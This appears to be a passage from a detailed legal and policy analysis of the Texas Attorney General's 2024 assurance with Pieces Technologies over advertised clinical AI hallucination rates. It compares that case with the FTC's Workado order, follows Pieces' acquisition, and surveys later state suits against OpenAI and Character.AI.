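The first difference, between "may have violated" and "likely inaccurate", is the most serious. "May have violated" describes a suspicion that the parties agreed not to test in court, while "likely inaccurate" is a conclusion about the numbers. The Office of the Texas Attorney General was also inconsistent within its release. It wrote in one paragraph that the investigation found Pieces "made deceptive claims", but in the next it made the weaker claim that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and "may have deceived hospitals".

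In the last two rows of the table, the office promised more than it had obtained. The agreement does not generally require Pieces to publish an error rate, and giving a hospital a document does not ensure that its nurses understand it. The office's statements fairly describe what the terms were meant to achieve, but a reader could easily have mistaken them for the terms themselves.

Some coverage then mixed up the two texts. State AG Report's *Generative AI Healthcare Company Settles with Texas AG over Product Safety* attributed to the assurance the press release's allegation that Pieces had deceived hospitals about accuracy and safety. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) reported that Pieces would disclose the "true extent" of its products' accuracy, but the word "true" was not in the release. Fox's article first appeared under a headline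 that called the matter a lawsuit, which the outlet later corrected.

### Does Pieces' reply hold up?

Pieces objected immediately. It told Fierce Healthcare that the release was "wholly inconsistent with" the assurance, and in a statement quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG*, it accused the attorney general's office of "dangerously" misrepresenting the assurance. The company had recently completed a funding round, so it had investors as well as hospitals to reassure.

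Pieces mainly argued that the assurance "makes no mention of the safety of Pieces products" and deals only with how the company reported hallucination rates. This accurately describes what Texas alleged. In the filing, the state objected to the metrics Pieces advertised and did not allege that the software had harmed a patient or was unsafe to use. Pieces had good reason to object when the attorney general's office announced the result in terms of danger to the public.

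Pieces described the allegations as though they were the entire agreement, but the agreement covers more. Paragraph 19 requires the company to tell customers about risks to patients and about misuses that could increase the chance of harm, which seem to be matters of safety. Paragraph 18 covers training data and paid endorsements, which have little to do with hallucination rates.

The company also said there was no evidence "that the public interest has ever been at risk". Neither the release nor the allegations in the filing identified an injured patient. But the release attributed the risk to deceptive claims about accuracy, and a hospital that overestimates a product's accuracy may check its output less carefully, which can put patients at risk before anyone is hurt. Whether that risk existed here depends on whether the advertised rate was wrong.

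Pieces's claims about the absence of a penalty, the five-year limit and the possibility of an early end were better supported. The company said it signed "to demonstrate leadership, transparency, and collaboration," but that explanation leaves out the release of the state's claims.

Pieces told The HIPAA Journal that it "believes strongly that it has accurately set forth its hallucination rate". In a longer version of the statement, published by Legal Newsline, the company praised its system for classifying errors by severity but did not define "severe" or give the counts behind the rate. Paragraph 17 may not have required it to include either in a reply to the press, but publishing them would have let hospitals judge whether "likely inaccurate" was fair.

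## Was it the first settlement of its kind, and what has followed?

The Office of the Texas Attorney General used the phrase "first-of-its-kind" twice on 18 September 2024. In the headline it described a "Healthcare Generative AI Investigation", and in the text it described the settlement. Law firms then repeated the claim in versions that differ in scope:

- In Law360, lawyers from Troutman Pepper called it the first attorney general settlement over generative AI under a state consumer protection act.
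- Manatt, in *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, called it the first state attorney general settlement over deceptive marketing of AI software.
- Hogan Lovells called it a first for Texas, against a generative AI company that used patient data and sold to health care facilities.
- Rangel called it the first settlement of any kind to address AI after an investigation into the truth of advertised metrics.

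None of the firms explained how it had looked for earlier cases. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* was more careful and attributed the phrase to Texas.

### Which version holds up?

Troutman's *Privacy, Security and AI Enforcement Report* (2026) offers a partial check. The firm counted 36 state actions on AI between 2020 and April 2026, with one from before 2024, nine from 2024, 14 from 2025 and 12 from 2026. The count includes official guidance as well as investigations and lawsuits, so very few earlier cases could have ended in a settlement. The firm tagged only one of the 36 as concerning AI in health care, presumably Pieces. This supports the attorney general's version, although the count comes from the firm whose lawyers made the claim in Law360.

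Troutman also put each action in a single category, so an AI case that was mainly about privacy would not appear among the 36. Law360's *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (2026) describes one such case from Texas, a $1.4 billion settlement with Meta, announced in July 2024, over biometric data and "related allegedly deceptive statements". The case concerned facial recognition, a form of AI. Manatt could answer that Texas did not accuse Meta of exaggerating how well its software worked, but the case still shows that "AI software" is too loose a term to support a claim to be first.

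The 2024 Law360 article avoids that problem by limiting its claim to generative AI. That claim is probably correct, and if so, the narrower claims about health care and Texas very likely are too. Rangel's version is the hardest to confirm because it also covers federal cases and every other kind of AI.

In April 2024, before the settlement, the Massachusetts attorney general warned in an advisory that a company could break that state's consumer protection law by misrepresenting an AI system's reliability. Texas seems to have been the first state to get a company to sign an agreement on that basis.

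### How lawyers and the health press read it

Most of the commentary came from law firms that advise technology and health-care companies, and they have a commercial reason to present a new case as a warning. Manatt told clients that states "do not need new legislation to regulate the use of AI". McDermott Will & Emery's *Texas AG's Landmark AI Settlement* made the same point. Because Pieces settled, no judge ruled on whether that view was correct.

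Hogan Lovells emphasized that regulators were watching AI in high-risk settings even when the buyers were businesses. It also cited Texas's suit against General Motors over the sale of drivers' data, filed a few weeks before the Pieces announcement, as a sign of how widely the attorney general's office was using the DTPA. Rangel told clients that the office had begun to scrutinize hallucination rates, particularly those that looked extremely good. If Rangel is right, a company takes a greater risk by advertising "<1 per 100,000" than by calling its product "highly accurate", although the precise figure is more useful to a hospital if the company can support it.

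WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* treats the case partly as a privacy matter and concludes that companies handling sensitive data face the most risk. The settlement only weakly supports this conclusion, because Texas objected to Pieces's advertising, not its handling of patient data. WilmerHale also says Texas believed Pieces had potentially harmed patients, which is more than the attorney general's office alleged.

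The health-technology press was more interested in whether such software works. Fox discussed the settlement alongside a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Mendel, a company that works on detecting hallucinations. The researchers had two general-purpose models summarize 50 detailed medical notes. OpenAI's GPT-4o put incorrect information into 21 of its summaries, and Meta's Llama 3 made 19 such errors. Mendel had an interest in finding errors, and the count includes errors that were not severe.

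Few commentators criticized the terms as weak or the evidence as thin. The lack of a payment was the most obvious thing to criticize, but it was not unusual. Troutman found that only 63 of 259 state investigations and actions (24%) had produced a payment. Some of the others were probably still open, so the final share will be higher.

### The Workado case

In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Workado over another advertised accuracy figure. Workado had claimed that its software could tell whether a person or an AI had written a text with 98 percent accuracy. The FTC put the figure at 53 percent for general-purpose content, and one of its officials said the product "did no better than a coin toss". Texas had not published a measurement contradicting Pieces's figures.

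The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes the measurement slightly differently, as about 53 percent accuracy on non-academic, AI-generated text. If the testers used only AI-written texts, the figure is the share the software caught and does not measure how often it wrongly flagged human writing. The FTC alleged that the model did poorly because its training suited it only to academic writing, while Workado's customers were submitting marketing copy.

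| | Pieces | Workado |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised figure | Severe hallucinations below 1 in 100,000 | 98% accuracy |
| Published contrary measurement | None | About 53% |
| Evidence for future claims | No unsubstantiated claims; explain any advertised metric or rely on an audit | Have evidence before making a claim, keep it and post a description of it online |
| Reports to the regulator | On demand | After one year, then yearly for three years |
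| Term | Five years | 20 years, with exceptions |
| Breach | Prima facie evidence of a DTPA violation | Civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation |

Workado paid nothing either, but the FTC obtained stricter terms than Texas did. The order's requirement to post a description of the evidence also addresses a weakness in the Texas agreement, which does not clearly oblige Pieces to disclose how many summaries it checked. However, the Workado order includes nothing like Pieces' duty to tell every customer about the product's risks. The FTC gave the order final approval in a 3–0 vote, on 28 August 2025 according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

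Workado's claim was much easier to test than Pieces'. A tester needed only texts of known origin, and 100 would have been plenty, because the tool would misjudge about two of them at its advertised accuracy and about 47 at its measured accuracy. To test Pieces' claim, Texas would have needed patients' records and physicians to read them.

Disproving Pieces' figure could still have taken far less work than confirming it. If the true rate was 0.1%, the ceiling Pieces had advertised in August 2023, a random sample of 3,000 summaries would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one severe error. At a rate of 0.001%, the chance would be only 3%, so even one severe error would have been strong evidence against the advertised figure. Physicians could have read the sample in 100 hours, at two minutes per summary. The two sides would first have had to agree on what "severe" meant, and detecting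 a smaller exaggeration would have required a larger sample.

### A new owner

On 30 September 2025, Smarter Technologies announced that it had bought Pieces. According to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas' Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches 'SmarterNotes' Clinical AI Solution*, Smarter Technologies was formed that May by the merger of three companies, all backed by New Mountain Capital, a New York firm that manages about $55 billion.

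Smarter Technologies used Pieces' software to launch SmarterNotes, which drafts clinical notes and looks for treatment and diagnoses that a hospital could bill for but has missed. A summary that invents a complication could already mislead a doctor, and now it could also lead the hospital to charge for a condition the patient never had.

The assurance binds Pieces' successors, but the announcement of the sale does not mention it. The announcement says SmarterNotes ensures "every note is accurate". Read literally, this is a stronger claim than the one Texas challenged, because it allows for no errors. Paragraph 17 of the assurance probably does not apply, since the claim contains no metric, but Paragraph 18 might, because it prohibits unsubstantiated claims about accuracy. Smarter Technologies could respond that no hospital would take the phrase literally, or that the assurance covers Pieces'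 products and not a new one that combines them with other software. The wording of the successor clause would matter a great deal in that argument.

Smarter Technologies also advertised several figures, including 69% to 76% fewer late nights spent by staff on paperwork. Paragraph 17 probably doesn't cover that figure either, since the figure describes an effect on staff and not the software's output. According to the announcement, Pieces' software has used AI to generate more than 10 million clinical documents. That total may include progress notes and discharge summaries, so it doesn't show that the number of shorter summaries had nearly doubled from 5.4 million.

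### Is the assurance still in force?

The settlement was probably the first of its kind. There is no public report that Texas has rescinded, modified or enforced it. Rangel expected the court to approve it within weeks of 20 September 2024. If the court did, the company could have asked for rescission from about the time of the sale. Without rescission, the duties will end in autumn 2029. The attorney general's office can demand information about compliance without announcing it, so it may have checked without any public report.

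Texas has since passed a law written specifically for AI, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (House Bill 149), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires health-care providers to tell patients when they use an AI system in their treatment. A company would have a weak argument that the Act makes the assurance unnecessary, because the two place duties on different people and concern different information. Under the Act, a hospital might have to tell the man taking a blood thinner that it uses AI, whereas paragraph 19 of the assurance is meant to warn his doctor that the software may list a stopped drug as current.

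### Texas v. OpenAI

Paxton used the DTPA against several much larger companies after the Pieces settlement. Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion in May 2025 over location tracking, private browsing and biometric data. Paxton sued Netflix, Meta and WhatsApp under the DTPA within a few days in May 2026, according to Crowell's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026).

On 23 October 2026 Paxton sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). According to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026), Texas accuses the defendants of breaking the DTPA and the SCOPE Act, a state law on children's safety online. It alleges that they failed to warn users of ChatGPT's dangers, did not verify users' ages, and presented ChatGPT as safe although it encouraged self-harm.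 The allegation closest to the Pieces case is that ChatGPT "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability".

Texas wants the usual civil penalties under the DTPA. It also wants the court to make the defendants give up their gains, ban OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in the state, and bar it from releasing any new model to Texans until an independent evaluator approves it. In *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, Smalley (2026) called the attempt to hold Altman personally liable unusual.

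OpenAI told Smalley that it works with experts to improve ChatGPT and reduce risks. It also said it would work with Texas on AI policies covering the whole industry, "not just one company". OpenAI did not address the individual allegations in its reply.

The two cases rest largely on the same statute, but Texas would have to prove different things in each. Pieces advertised a number, so a court could have examined what the company counted and whether it counted correctly. The claims about ChatGPT's safety are general, and Texas supports its case with particular incidents. One is the death of a Texas teenager in 2025. The teenager's parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT had advised that it was safe to combine kratom, a herbal drug, with the sedative Xanax. Such incidents could show that the product is dangerous, but Texas would still have to connect them to something OpenAI misrepresented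 or failed to disclose.

The two companies also have different customers. Pieces sold to hospitals, which could negotiate contracts and whose staff could check a summary against the record. ChatGPT's users include children, and many pay nothing. OpenAI would therefore struggle to argue, as Pieces might have been able to, that it is covered by the Act's exemption for transactions worth more than $500,000.

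Texas is also asking for much more outside supervision in the OpenAI case. Pieces can keep selling its software without anyone's prior approval, but an evaluator with the powers Texas wants could keep a new OpenAI model off the Texas market.

Klibanoff noted that OpenAI competes with Elon Musk, who was funding Paxton's campaign for the US Senate, and that Texas had taken no action against Musk over his chatbot, Grok. This is a reason to question how Paxton chose his targets, though it doesn't affect whether the allegations are true.

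### Other states, and a new attorney general

Kentucky sued the chatbot company Character.AI in January 2026, in what Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) called the first state case over harm from a chatbot. Florida later brought what its Attorney General's office described in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* as the first state suit against OpenAI. Eight more states sued OpenAI in mid-October, alleging among other things that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

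Pieces may still be the only generative AI developer to have signed a settlement with a state, as no later one has come to light. Several states had been investigating Character.AI since a 2024 wrongful death lawsuit and had identified possible violations of consumer protection law, but the company went bankrupt before they reached a settlement. According to the Illinois Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), 40 attorneys general then asked the bankruptcy court to protect users in any sale.

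Nathan Johnson, a Democratic state senator and corporate litigator from Dallas, will succeed Paxton as attorney general in January 2027. He won the election on 3 November 2026 and is the first Democrat to win the office since 1994. San Angelo LIVE!'s *In Major Upset, Nathan Johnson Takes Texas Attorney General's Office for Democrats* (2026) lists consumer protection among his promised priorities. Johnson will inherit the suit against OpenAI and the Pieces assurance, which will have nearly three years left. He will decide whether to ask Smarter Technologies for proof of compliance and how to answer any request to end the agreement early.
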